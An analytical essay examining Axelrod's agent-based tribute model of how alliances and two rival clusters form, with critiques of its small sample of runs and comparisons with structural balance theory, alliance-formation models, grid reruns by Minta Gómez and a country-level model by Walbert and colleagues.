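Members of a cluster sometimes refuse to pay each other, which starts a civil war. The strongest member can usually prevent this by taking sides. Suppose it has a wealth of 10,000, and a member with 300 could demand tribute from a neighbour with 200. If the strongest member is more committed to the demander, it joins the demand and the target pays. If it is more committed to the target, the demander would be on the weaker side, so it makes no demand.

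But if a member is equally committed to both sides, it stays neutral. The target would then lose 200 by paying and 75 by fighting, so it fights. Other members may join in if they favour one side.

Since commitment can't rise above 100%, a strong actor that has dealt with the same members for long enough will often be fully committed to all of them. It then favours none of them over the others and stops keeping the peace. The most tightly bound clusters can therefore have civil wars that looser ones might avoid.

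A civil war lowers the commitment between the two opponents by 10 percentage points. Two members that start at 100% would have to fight six times, with no payments or shared fights in between, before they fell below 50% and no longer belonged to the same cluster.

### Did it help to start rich?

Fourteen of the fifty actors had more than 10,000 in wealth after 1,000 years, which Axelrod counted as quite successful. Seven of them had started with more than the average wealth and seven with less, so he concluded that starting wealth makes no difference in the long run.

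Axelrod's standard for success is modest, since an average actor left alone would have ended with wealth of 20,400. The 36 actors who did not meet it finished with less than half of what they would have had alone, so tribute and war left at least 72% of all actors worse off.

One of Axelrod's two reasons why early wealth doesn't help is that a rich actor is a lucrative target for other strong actors. This doesn't fit the program's rule at the start of a run. Every actor can then pay the full tribute, so a demander prefers the poorer of its two neighbours. Wealth can attract demands later, once some actors have fallen below 250 and can no longer pay in full.

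Axelrod's other reason, overconfidence, is more convincing. Every demand at the start leads to a fight, so the demander loses wealth and collects no tribute. Richer actors are more likely to have a poorer neighbour, so they make more of these losing demands. He noted that the problem would disappear if actors started with wealth of more than 1,000, because their neighbours would then pay.

The differences in starting wealth were also small. The largest possible gap between two actors was 200, less than one tribute payment and equal to ten harvests. We can't infer from the result what would happen to an actor that started ten times as rich as its neighbours.

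### How much can five runs support?

The rules can bring down the strongest actor, as happened in population 1, and a second strong actor can grow up inside a cluster, as happened in population 3. The five runs are much weaker evidence of what usually happens. With a collapse in one run out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. For the fourteen successful actors, the same method gives a range of 23% to 77% for the share that start above the average. Early wealth could therefore be a considerable advantage without showing up in five runs. Even these ranges for the successful actors are too narrow, because actors on the same ring affect each other's fortunes and so aren't independent cases.

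Axelrod also concluded that "things usually don't settle down". Population 2 looks like a counterexample, since it went 800 years without a fight, but he had some further evidence from runs of up to 10,000 years, in which he saw repeated large wars.

Another of Axelrod's models shows how five runs can mislead. In 1986 he studied whether a group can maintain a norm against cheating if its members punish both cheats and anyone who fails to punish cheats. He ran the model five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

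Galan and Izquierdo also checked a simpler version without the second kind of punishment. Axelrod's five runs of it had produced three completely different outcomes, but his conclusion that the norm would usually collapse was right. They didn't blame him for the small samples, because their own analysis needed far more computing power than he could have had in 1986.

That excuse is weaker for the tribute model. A run took 23 seconds on Axelrod's Macintosh, so he could have done 1,000 of them in under six and a half hours. The analysis took longer, and he said it could last days or weeks. He may well have seen more histories than he described, since a comment in the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site gives the usual number of populations as 50. But the chapter gives no statistics on a larger set of base-case runs. Later researchers, such as Minta Gómez, analysed versions of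 the model statistically.

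## Why do the actors split into two clusters?

The actors split because each fight strengthens commitments within each side and weakens those between opponents, so the actors are likely to line up the same way in the next dispute between the two sides. After enough of these fights, the members of each side are all committed to each other at 50% or more, which makes each side a cluster.

Axelrod found that commitments typically develop in two stages. At first, actors have weak ties to neighbours and sometimes to neighbours of neighbours. Later, the ring divides into two clusters. Population 2, which went on to have eight centuries without a fight, passed through both stages in its first 50 years.

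### Population 2 from year 25 to year 50

In year 25, only 9 of the 45 pairs of actors had any commitment to each other, and only actors 8 and 9 had reached 50%. Actors 6 and 7 had no commitment to any other actor. By year 50, actors 4 to 7 formed one cluster and the other six formed the second. Of the 21 pairs inside the clusters, 17 had a commitment of 100%, and the lowest was 60%. The 24 pairs with one actor in each cluster had no commitment.

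The early ties did not predict the result well. In year 25, actor 4 was 20% committed to actor 3 and 30% committed to actor 5. In year 50, it was fully committed to actor 5 and not at all to actor 3. Axelrod's list of the payments and fights involving actor 5 in these years helps explain why.

Between years 30 and 36, actors 4 and 5 took part in the same six fights, three times on opposite sides and three times as allies. In year 32, actor 5 helped defend actor 4 against actor 3, and then actor 4 attacked actor 5 with actor 3's help. Each fight cancelled the effect of the one before, so the commitment between actors 4 and 5 alternated between 20% and 30%.

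Meanwhile, actor 5 was gaining steadier partners on its other side. It paid tribute to 6 in year 30, and 6 helped defend it in year 32. In year 34, it collected tribute from 7, which it could reach because 6 supported it. When 5 attacked 4 in year 35, both 6 and 7 fought for 5, while 3 fought for 4. Axelrod uses this fight to illustrate the mechanism, as 5 became more committed to 6 and 7 and less committed to 4.

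The fights then became larger. Between years 36 and 41, actors 8 and 2 made a total of four attacks on actor 7, with help from most or all of the actors that would form the larger cluster. Actors 5 and 6 defended actor 7 every time, and actor 4 stayed neutral. Four more fights between years 46 and 48 involved all ten actors, and actor 4 now sided with actors 5, 6 and 7.

Adding up the events on the list gives actor 5's commitments at the end of selected years:

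| Year | With actor 4 | With actor 6 | With actor 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| 35 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 38 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 42 | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| 46 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 48 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Axelrod's table of commitments for year 50 also gives 100% for actors 4 and 5, so the list appears to leave out two events.

Actor 5's ties with 6 and 7 started with payments but grew mostly through fights. The tie with 6 rose from zero to 100% through three payments and seven fights, and the tie with 7 did so through two payments and eight fights.

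Actor 4 probably joined the cluster because of tribute too. It stayed neutral when 8 attacked 7 in year 41 but took 7's side against 8 in year 46, so by then it must have been more committed to 7 than to 8. The most likely cause is a payment between 4 and 7, which would not appear in the list because the list covers only events that involve actor 5.

### How one fight shapes the next

The feedback is easier to see in a smaller example with five neighbouring actors, where the rest of the ring stays neutral. Actors 1 and 2 each have a 10% commitment to actor 3 but none to each other. Actors 4 and 5 have a 10% commitment to each other, and actors 3 and 4 have the strongest commitment, at 20%.

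Now suppose that 3 and 4 fight. Actors 1 and 2 support 3, and 5 supports 4. The table shows what happens if the same sides fight five times with no payments in between:

| Pair | Start | Fight 1 | Fight 2 | Fight 3 | Fight 4 | Fight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 and 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
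| 4 and 5 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pair that starts at zero needs five shared fights to reach 50%. Actors 1 and 2 reach it without paying each other, because both support 3. After the fifth fight, actors 1, 2 and 3 form one cluster and actors 4 and 5 form another.

The first fight changes who can threaten whom. Before it, actor 3 is more committed to actor 4 than to actor 2, so 4 could threaten 2 with 3's support. Afterwards, 3 has a 20% commitment to 2 and only 10% to 4. In a dispute between 2 and 4, 3 would now support 2, and the other actors would take the same sides as before.

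Each fight widens the gap between an actor's commitments to its own side and to the other by up to 20 percentage points. A small initial preference can therefore become a lasting one, but only if the same actors keep ending up on the same side. Actors 4 and 5 in population 2 fought often in the early 30s, but their tie did not grow until the sides stopped changing.

### Why two clusters and not three?

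Axelrod doesn't explain why there are usually two clusters. Having two sides in every fight isn't enough to produce this result, because actors with no commitment to either side stay neutral. Three clusters with no ties between them could therefore coexist.

The rules suggest why three clusters would be fragile. Suppose the clusters are X, Y and Z, and a single payment creates a 10% tie between *x*, a member of X, and its neighbour *z*, a member of Z. If *z* fights a member of Y, *x* joins alongside the whole of Z and gains a commitment to all of Z's members. If *x* then fights a member of Y, all of X and all of Z support it. After these two fights, every member of X has some commitment to every member of Z, and further wars against Y would merge the two clusters.

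When only two clusters remain, they have no third cluster to fight together. A payment can still create a tie between the clusters, but their next war puts the payer and the collector on opposite sides and removes the tie. The process that reduces three clusters to two therefore tends to stop at two.

In many cases, Axelrod found a less tidy division than in population 2, with two large clusters and one or two actors that belonged to both. This overlap can last because an actor that is fully committed to everyone in both clusters stays neutral in their wars, and a neutral actor's commitments don't change. But its commitments to the two sides must be exactly equal. If the actor is 100% committed to one side and 90% to the other, it joins the first side, and five such fights push its commitment to the second below 50%.

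### Two variations that isolate the mechanism

In the version of the chapter on the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems website, Axelrod briefly describes two variations that help separate the effect of commitment from that of wealth.

In one version of the model, actors ignore wealth when they make demands, and every target fights. Two clear clusters still form, so the split does not depend on actors picking weak victims or on targets weighing the cost of a fight.

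The rule for damage can explain why one of the two clusters ended up with virtually all the wealth. Suppose two fully committed clusters hold 55% and 45% of the wealth and keep fighting with no harvests in between. The weaker one has nothing left after five fights. In the base case, a target can often limit its losses by paying, but here it can't.

This variation can't have started from zero commitments, though Axelrod doesn't mention this. If nobody has any commitments, nobody has allies, so each fight involves only two actors and creates no ties. Later in a run, a fight can still create new ties only among actors that are already connected, for example through a shared ally. An isolated actor can gain a tie only through a payment, and nobody pays in this variation.

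The log at the top of the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site supports this. In version 3.8, Axelrod added a rule for choosing random targets, described as "for checking loyalty only variant", and an option for random starting commitments. If he used both together, most pairs began with some commitment, and the fights sorted an already connected ring into two sides. In that case, the variation shows that fights can divide an existing network of ties, but in the base case tribute has to build that network first.

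In the other variation, two neighbours started with a 10% commitment to each other, and all other commitments were zero. The pair developed complete commitment and tended to prosper. Unlike actors in the base case, each has an ally from the beginning. Every fight they share against an outsider raises their commitment by 10 percentage points, so nine fights would take it from 10% to 100%.

The initial help is only 40 units, or 10% of the average starting wealth, and a single fight between the two actors at the start would reduce the tie to zero. Axelrod doesn't say how many runs there were or how often the tie failed to grow.

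### What can undo the split?

Tribute across the border works against the split because it adds 10 points to the tie between payer and collector. However, when two clusters are about equally strong, only targets with wealth of about 1,000 or more pay. Ties across the border should therefore form more easily once the actors there are rich, which may be how some actors came to belong to both clusters.

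A civil war within one cluster can strengthen a tie between the clusters. Suppose actor 3 has a 10% commitment to actor 4, which belongs to the other cluster, and 4 then fights actor 5, a member of 4's own cluster. If 3 has no commitment to 5, it joins 4's side. The commitment between 3 and 4 rises to 20%, while the commitment between 4 and 5 falls. If the clusters don't fight each other, a few more payments and civil wars could move 4 into 3's cluster.

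Civil wars also weaken a cluster, especially if other members take sides. A fight of two members against two reduces four ties inside the cluster by 10 points each. A war against the other cluster strengthens these ties again because all the members fight on the same side.

A ring doesn't always have a settled split. In year 911 of population 1, the richest actor was only 10% committed to actor 9, its ally in the first world war, and Axelrod described the two sides as "emerging" clusters. Either the ring had gone nine centuries without dividing along these lines, or an earlier division had broken down.

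### Structural balance theory

Social psychologists had reached a similar result in a different way. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, expressed an idea of the psychologist Fritz Heider mathematically. They drew people as points and relations between them as lines, with +1 for liking and −1 for disliking. A cycle is a closed loop of lines, and its sign is the product of the signs along it. The network is balanced if every cycle is positive.

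A triangle of three friends is balanced, and so is one in which two friends share an enemy, because (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1. A triangle is unbalanced if someone has two friends who dislike each other, or if all three are enemies.

If everyone either likes or dislikes everyone else, balance requires that either all are friends or they form two groups, with friendship inside each and hostility between them. Any person's friends must like each other, the person's enemies must like each other, and each friend must dislike each enemy. Otherwise, that person and two of the others would form an unbalanced triangle. The person and their friends therefore make up one group, and the enemies make up the other. *Analysis of a continuous-time model of structural balance* (2010) notes that one of the groups may be empty.

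The result resembles year 50 of population 2, but the theorem doesn't strictly predict it. Cartwright and Harary distinguished disliking someone from merely not liking them. Commitment in the tribute model can't fall below zero, so actors on opposite sides of the border are indifferent to each other, not hostile. With no negative relations, every cycle is positive and any pattern of commitments is balanced, including one with three clusters.

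A single fight matches a balanced network more closely. If fighting on the same side counts as friendship and fighting on opposite sides as hostility, a fight that involves all ten actors is a balanced network with two groups. The model imposes this pattern during the fight, and the changes in commitment then preserve part of it. But an enemy's enemy becomes a friend only by joining the same fight. If actors 1 and 3 each fight actor 2 on separate occasions, they gain no commitment to each other.

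The 1956 theorem describes balanced networks without explaining how they come about. Later researchers added rules for change. In one well-known version, the friendliness between *i* and *j*, written *x*<sub>*ij*</sub>, changes at a rate that depends on how they feel about everyone else:

d*x*<sub>*ij*</sub>/d*t* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *x*<sub>*ik*</sub> *x*<sub>*kj*</sub>

Two people grow friendlier if they mostly like and dislike the same others, and more hostile if they mostly disagree. *Community detectability and structural balance dynamics in signed networks* (2019) reports that a network following this rule from a random start almost always becomes balanced, forming either two hostile factions or one harmonious group. In *Social Balance on Networks*, relations in unbalanced triangles switch one at a time between friendly and unfriendly, and making the network friendlier can tip it into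 a "utopia" where everyone is friends.

In both the balance models and the tribute model, agreement about third parties strengthens a relationship. But many balance models assume that everyone has a relationship with everyone else. According to *Structural Balance and Interpersonal Appraisals Dynamics* (2020), earlier models either reached balance only in such networks, got stuck in unbalanced states, or produced values that grew without limit. The tribute model starts with no relationships, and Axelrod's cap on commitment prevents unlimited growth.

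### When everyone joins one alliance

Shared conflict can also unite a whole group. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, modelled how early humans might have moved from ape-like hierarchies to egalitarian bands. The individuals in the model differ in fighting ability and have an "affinity" for each other, which corresponds to commitment in Axelrod's model but can be negative.

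Conflicts start between random pairs. In the standard settings, every other member of the group has a 50% chance of noticing, and may then help one of the two opponents. The chance of helping someone rises with affinity, from 5% at zero affinity to 50% at an affinity of about 6. After the conflict, affinity changes by +1 between winners, +0.5 between losers and −0.5 between opponents. It also fades with time.

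The 5% chance lets strangers help each other, so alliances can start without tribute. Under suitable conditions, lasting alliances form, often several in the same group. Gavrilets and colleagues then added births and deaths. When newcomers inherit few of an older member's ties, a small number of alliances persist. When they inherit most of those ties, large alliances win more conflicts, their members have more successors, and the alliances grow until one can include the entire group.

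The single alliance may not last. In some runs, it stayed fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, then quickly broke up through internal conflicts once everyone belonged. Gavrilets and colleagues estimated that it is stable if

2*αNω*² / *μ* > 10 (var *δ* / *δ̄*² + 1 − *ω*²)

Here *α* is the rate of conflicts, *N* the size of the group, *ω* the chance of noticing a conflict and *μ* the rate at which affinity fades. *δ̄* and the variance are the mean and variance of the four changes in affinity after a conflict. For a group of 20 with the standard settings, the left side is 200 and the right side about 278, so the alliance should be unstable. It did break up in the run shown for these settings, with full inheritance. Halving *μ* doubles the left side to 400, and in the run with that setting the group reached the egalitarian state.

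Inheritance is probably the main reason this model can end with one alliance, because it lets a large alliance absorb outsiders. In the tribute model, the ten actors never die or get replaced, so a cluster can gain a member only if an existing actor's commitments change. Wars between the clusters keep removing the ties that would make this possible.

The size of the changes matters too. Gavrilets and colleagues found that a single alliance can't be stable if the four changes in affinity have a negative average. In their model the average is +0.125. Fights in the tribute model add and remove equal amounts of commitment, so the average is zero and the condition above would fail for a group of any size. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the tribute model, because tribute also adds commitment and equally committed actors stay neutral, but it suggests that Axelrod's fights alone would not hold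 a single alliance together.

Gavrilets and colleagues often found several alliances where Axelrod usually found two, partly because many individuals in their model miss any given conflict, so separate alliances can form without being drawn into the same wars. In the tribute model, every actor knows about every dispute and must take part if it has even a slight preference between the sides and contiguity allows it. Geography alone doesn't seem to create the clusters, since they also form on the two-dimensional map that Minta Gómez used.

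The models also count alliances differently. Axelrod requires every pair in a cluster to have a commitment of at least 50%. Gavrilets and colleagues count two individuals as allies once each has more than a 7.5% chance of helping the other, and they treat any connected chain of allies as one alliance. Under a chain rule like this, Axelrod's runs in which an actor belonged to both clusters would count as having one alliance at the end instead of two.

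## Which results survive when the rules or the map change?

The split into two clusters and the fights between committed actors both survive on a much larger map. But the endless upheaval seems to stop when alliances can't change, and in one version it also stops when fights do more damage or harvests are much larger. One actor comes to dominate in some versions but not in others.

### Four more variations by Axelrod

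Axelrod tried four other variations besides the wealth-blind and single-tie ones. He describes each in a few sentences and gives no figures, not even the number of runs. The program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site shows what he changed, since each variation needs only one or two different settings at the top of the code.

The simplest change is to run the model for longer. In runs of up to 10,000 years, large wars kept recurring and strong actors kept rising and falling. The wars could have stopped, because an actor with wealth of 1,000 or more never refuses a demand. No war can start while every actor has at least that much, and fifty undisturbed harvests add 1,000. Tribute probably prevents this by keeping the weak members of each cluster poor.

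Axelrod also tried a better rule for making demands. In the base case, an actor may threaten a target that is bound to refuse. The careful rule, called A3 in the program, multiplies a target's value by 1 if the target would pay and by 0 if it would fight. Under this rule, actor 5 in the worked example of a fight would have made no demand, because its only possible targets, actors 6 and 7, would both have fought.

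Axelrod tested the careful rule by giving actor 5 a different rule from the other nine actors. Actor 5 did much better than the others when it alone was careful, and worse than them when it alone used the old rule. So if actors copied whoever was doing well, the careful rule should spread and then last.

The program has an option for this kind of copying. Actor 5 tries a changed rule in each population, and if it ends up richer than the average of the other nine actors, all ten use its rule in the next population. Axelrod reports no results from this option. The test is also noisy, because luck can make an actor rich or poor in a single population.

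Axelrod doesn't discuss a ring of ten careful actors, but it would be very different from the base case. A careful actor predicts the target's decision with the same calculation that the target uses, so no target would ever refuse a demand and there would be no wars. There would also be no demands for the first 26 years, because a target with at least 300 pays only a demander with more than 1,000, and no actor would have that much yet. After that, tribute would transfer wealth without destroying any, so the average actor would have 20,400 after 1,000 years, the same as if there had been no tribute.

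Peace would also stop the process that divides the ring. If nobody fought, commitments would never fall, and two actors that paid the same collector would not become more committed to each other. The sharp split into two clusters therefore seems to depend on demands that actors with a little foresight would not have made.

### Does commitment pay?

Axelrod also tested whether an actor gains from having commitments. In one version of the model, everyone's commitments could grow except those to and from actor 5. Actor 5 therefore never had an ally and never helped anyone, and it did very poorly. In the opposite version, only commitments to and from actor 5 could grow, and actor 5 did very well.

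Contiguity helps explain both results. An isolated actor 5 can threaten only its two neighbours, but distant actors can reach it through allies in between. Any actor with a tie to the attacker prefers the attacker to 5, so all nine others could fight 5 together. Each fight would also strengthen the attackers' ties with each other.

In the opposite version, only actor 5 can build a large alliance. The others have no commitments to each other, so only actor 5 could let one of them through to a more distant target.

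These results show that commitment helps an actor compete with the others on its ring, but not that commitments make the ring as a whole better off. In the five runs of the base case, at least 72% of the actors ended up poorer than they would have been alone. A run without commitments would show how much of this loss comes from alliances, but Axelrod doesn't report one.

### What if distance doesn't matter?

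In the fourth variation, every actor can reach every other, as naval powers can. Axelrod found that a single powerful actor tends to dominate and that commitments become relatively dense.

This version has contiguity switched off. The active actor considers all nine others as targets, and each of the remaining eight joins the side it prefers, wherever it is on the ring. The number of actors and the other rules stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of geography.

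The change matters from the first turn, when only the poorest of the ten actors has no target, compared with one actor in three in the base case. The other nine would all choose the poorest as their first victim, because it is the most vulnerable and every actor can pay the full 250.

Later in the run, neutral actors no longer block the strongest member of a fully committed cluster, so it can collect tribute from every other member. This may be why one actor gets so far ahead.

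Axelrod guessed that a two-dimensional map would fall between these two cases, because each actor would have more neighbours than on the ring but couldn't reach everyone. Researchers later put the model on such a map.

### A second program on the ring

In 2008, Ortiz, Cosenza and colleagues, physicists in Venezuela and Spain, wrote their own version of the model. Their paper, *Modelo sociodinámico de formación de coaliciones y conflictos*, used Axelrod's ring of ten actors and all his settings. Running a second program with the same rules can show whether the results come from the rules or from a quirk of the original code.

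Their evidence for the two clusters is weaker than it looks. Their two tables show the commitments at times labelled 50 and 500, with two separate clusters by the second. But these tables match Axelrod's for years 25 and 50 of population 2, including which actors have no ties at first and how many pairs later reach 100%. Two random runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so the tables probably repeat Axelrod's example rather than independently confirm it.

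A similar doubt applies to imperial overstretch. Ortiz and colleagues show an empire falling between years 881 and 887, with actors 1 to 5 fighting actors 6 to 10. Another talk by Ortiz Silva, *Modelo sociodinámico de formación de coaliciones y conflictos*, gives the same two sides but dates the collapse to years 931 to 937. Both describe two world wars followed by five more, exactly as in Axelrod's population 1. The dates and sides differ from Axelrod's, so these may be new runs, but the identical sequence of wars makes them doubtful as independent evidence.

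The group added measurements of the size of conflicts, both on the ring and on a grid of 10 by 10 actors. They counted the members of each alliance and the wealth lost, and reported that both follow power laws. Under a power law, an event's frequency falls as a fixed power of its size, so very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

A ring of ten actors is too small to show which curve the number of participants in a fight follows, because that number can only range from two to ten and many curves would fit. The grid allows fights with up to 100 participants, so it provides a better test.

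The grid had a different problem, because the group used 100 actors but kept Axelrod's three chances a year to make a demand. The actors harvested 2,000 units of wealth a year, or about 667 for every chance to make a demand, compared with 67 in the base case. Wealth could therefore build up much faster between disputes, and this, rather than the map, might explain any difference from the ring.

### A hundred actors on a grid

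Minta Gómez corrected this imbalance in 2024, in what appears to be the most recent full rerun of Axelrod's rules. Cosenza, one of the 2008 group, supervised the work. The main version has 100 actors on a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has four neighbours. There are 33 chances to make a demand each year, or about 61 units of harvest per chance. The other settings are Axelrod's, and there were 50 runs of 1,000 years.

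Contiguity on a grid means that a demander can reach a target through any unbroken path of actors who support the demander. One neutral actor can close a route on the ring, but on the grid there are usually ways around it.

Two clusters also formed here, at least in the run that Minta Gómez shows in detail. After 10 years there were only a few ties between neighbours. Groups were visible by year 50, and by year 100 there were two clusters with no commitments of 50% or more between them. Both clusters lasted, although the ties inside them varied and some actors changed sides.

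This result is useful evidence because 100 actors could form many clusters. It fits the argument that wars against a common opponent tend to merge clusters until only two remain. But it comes from one run, and the thesis doesn't report how many of the other 49 runs ended the same way.

These clusters are also looser than Axelrod's, in which every two members must be committed to each other. Minta Gómez linked every pair with a commitment of at least 50% and then used the Louvain method, an algorithm that looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. Two members of such a group need not be committed to each other.

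### Wars on the grid

The runs on the grid also showed upheaval, and their histories again differed greatly. In one, total wealth stayed below about 150,000 for some 600 years, doubled, and then fell sharply near the end. In another, it was very low for 300 years and later reached about 400,000. In a third, it reached 300,000 before year 400, then fell substantially and never recovered.

All of these totals are low. The grid held an average of 270,000 units of wealth over the last 500 years of all 50 runs. Without tribute and war, the average would have been about 1.54 million, so the actors had less than a fifth of what they could have had.

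Minta Gómez also looked at when the worst wars happened, defined as those that coincided with unusually large falls in total wealth. They came in bursts separated by long calm periods, much like the world wars of population 1.

For the last 500 years of each run, the thesis counts every fight:

| | Grid | Everyone can reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to make a demand | 825,000 | 825,000 |
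| Fights | 196,529 | 491,220 |
| Share of chances that led to a fight | 24% | 60% |
| Fights per year | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Fights between actors at least 50% committed to each other | 168,249 (86%) | 444,188 (90%) |
| Other fights | 28,280 | 47,032 |

Minta Gómez calls the fights between committed actors civil wars. Their high share on the grid matters for judging whether a cluster acts as one, but geography explains much of it. About half of all fights on the grid were between immediate neighbours, and most neighbours belong to the same cluster. For example, if two clusters divided the grid into two solid bands, only 20 of the 200 neighbouring pairs would lie across the border. Actors that ignored clusters and attacked neighbours at random would then fight members of their own cluster 90% of the time.

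The 86% figure suggests that commitment gives actors little protection from each other, but it doesn't show that commitment makes them more likely to fight. Axelrod mentions civil wars on the ring but doesn't count them, so we can't say whether they were as common there.

Most fights on the grid were small. The number of participants, *x*, roughly followed a truncated power law, which is a power law with an extra factor that makes very large events rarer:

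frequency ∝ *x*<sup>−1.57</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>

According to this formula, a fight with 20 participants is about 44 times rarer than a fight with two. The truncated curve fitted clearly better than the pure power law that the 2008 group reported. But Minta Gómez compared only these two curves for the grid, so another heavy-tailed curve might fit just as well.

### Inequality and dominance

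To measure inequality, Minta Gómez used the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one actor has everything:

*G* = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*j*</sub>| / (2*N* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of actors and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the wealth of actor *i*. Starting wealths between 300 and 500 give an index of about 0.08. In one run on the grid, the index rose to about 0.85 and stayed near that level. Its average over the last 500 years of all 50 runs was 0.86. So a few actors held most of the wealth, much as on Axelrod's ring.

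The results were very different when Minta Gómez let all 100 actors reach each other. Axelrod had found that one actor tends to dominate in this case, but in Minta Gómez's runs no actor dominated for long. The Gini index was lower, at 0.72, and total wealth averaged just 1,900, or 19 units per actor, which is less than a single harvest.

The actors' poverty seems to explain the lower inequality better than Minta Gómez's suggestion that wealth flows more easily through a fully connected network. When total wealth is smaller than one year's harvest, and every actor receives an equal share of that harvest, no actor can stay much richer than the others for long.

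The number of actors may explain why the two versions differ on dominance. A fight in which everyone is fully committed destroys a quarter of all wealth, whether there are ten actors or 100. But ten actors have three chances a year to start such a fight, while 100 actors have 33. Three of these fights would leave 42% of the wealth, and 20 would leave 0.3%. Fights in the fully connected version were smaller than this but still large, with a typical size of roughly 20 participants according to the fitted curve.

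A large fortune could therefore last among Axelrod's ten actors but be impossible among 100. Running the fully connected version with ten, 30 and 100 actors would test this explanation. Until someone does this, we can't conclude from either result what happens in general when distance doesn't matter.

The versions do give similar results for commitments. Axelrod found dense commitments without contiguity. In the run that Minta Gómez shows, the network of commitments was sparse in year 5 and tangled by year 500. By year 1,000 it had dense clusters with fewer links between them.

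These figures don't support Axelrod's guess about two-dimensional maps, since inequality was higher on the grid than in the fully connected version. But they aren't a fair test of it, because the Gini index measures inequality among all actors rather than the lead of the richest one, and the thesis includes no ring of 100 actors for comparison.

### How much depends on the numbers?

Axelrod called his settings somewhat arbitrary. Minta Gómez tested whether the results hold for other values, using a simplified model because checking every possible target on the grid took too much computing time.

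In the grid runs, the number of fights roughly halved with each extra step between attacker and target. The simplified model follows this pattern by drawing one random target for each active actor, with nearer targets more likely. The actor makes a demand if its side is stronger and otherwise does nothing. Alliances no longer have to be contiguous. The results therefore show the simpler model's sensitivity and apply to Axelrod's model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

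The first test varied the damage rate, which is 25% in the base case. At 25%, inequality and commitments were still changing after 200,000 turns, or about 6,000 years. At 50%, 57% and 100%, both became fairly stable after the first half of the run, and inequality stayed high.

The rule for paying suggests that fewer threats lead to war when fighting is more destructive because targets are more likely to pay. In the base case, a lone demander needs wealth of 1,000 to make a target without allies pay the full tribute. At a damage rate of 50% it needs 500, and at 100% it needs 250. Every actor has at least that much at the start.

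Minta Gómez found that commitments also fail to develop when the damage rate is zero, but for the opposite reason. Fighting then destroys no wealth, so every target fights and nobody pays tribute. This supports the earlier point that fights can't create alliances between actors who have no commitments to each other yet.

The second test varied the harvest. With no harvest, one or two actors ended up with all the wealth and the fighting stopped. With a harvest of 50, inequality and commitments kept fluctuating. With harvests of 100, 150 or 200, inequality was much lower and the system settled early. An actor that receives 200 a year can replace a full tribute payment in 15 months, so extortion can't keep anyone poor for long.

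Minta Gómez tested many combinations of damage rate, harvest and tribute, averaging 20 runs for each. With a higher tribute, keeping inequality low took a larger harvest. Commitments varied most when the damage rate was low and the harvest was below about 90. Axelrod's base case, with a damage rate of 25% and a harvest of 20, is well inside this range. His finding that things usually don't settle down may therefore depend as much on the numbers he chose as on tribute and commitment.

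### Real countries with fixed alliances

Walbert, Caton and Norgaard (2018), in *Countries as Agents in a Global-Scale Computational Model*, changed both the rules and the starting point. They began with the countries and formal defence pacts that existed in 1945, 1960, 1980 and 2007, rather than growing alliances from nothing. They used steel production as a proxy for wealth. The longer a pact between two countries had lasted, the larger the share of its wealth each would contribute to the other's defence.

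These shares never change during a run. Several other rules also differ from Axelrod's:

- Pacts are only for defence, so an attacker fights alone.
- Countries don't threaten their allies, which rules out civil wars in Axelrod's sense.
- Tribute is a percentage of the target's wealth, and the researchers varied it from 1% to 100%.
- After a payment, the two countries never threaten each other again, but they don't promise to help each other either.
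- An ally that helps in a war loses everything it contributed. In the base case, it would lose about a quarter of its contribution if the two sides were equally strong.

They also included a setting called "democratic efficiency", which controls how reliably countries act on their calculations of cost and benefit. Each year, 23 randomly chosen countries can make a demand. That number is roughly the average number of international disputes in the four starting years. The researchers ran every combination of ten tribute rates and ten levels of efficiency 100 times, for a total of 10,000 runs per starting year. They also did more runs with finer steps.

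A typical run began with many wars, then settled into a fixed hierarchy of payers and collectors. After that, wealth grew at the rate the model allows. Walbert and colleagues contrast this with the endless upheaval in Axelrod's model and think the fixed alliances probably explain the difference.

The collapse in population 1 supports this explanation. The richest actor would have lost only a small part of its wealth in each world war if its commitment had stayed at 10%. Fixed commitments can't stop wars from starting, but they prevent this kind of escalation and keep actors from drifting between alliances.

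But the permanent truces could also explain why the system settles. Each payment removes one pair of countries from all future disputes, so there can never be more payments than pairs, and payments would eventually stop even if alliances could change. A cleaner test would be to run Axelrod's base case until two clusters had formed, then freeze the commitments and leave every other rule unchanged.

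Higher tribute rates generally meant more wars and a much poorer world. Suppose a country with wealth of 200 threatens one with 100. Fighting would cost the target 50, a quarter of the attacker's wealth, so it would pay a tribute of 20% of its own wealth but refuse one of 60%. As long as the attacker is richer, a tribute of 25% or less always costs the target less than a war.

An exception occurred when one country was far richer than all the others, as the United States was in 1945 and China was in 2007 by steel production. In these cases, world wealth rose again as the tribute rate approached 100%. The leading country took nearly everything from its victims early on, which left them unable to fight later.

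Wars also became rare when democratic efficiency fell below 10%, even at the highest tribute rates, because attackers seldom carried out their threats. The upheaval in Axelrod's model may therefore also end if actors who demand tribute can back down when they are refused.

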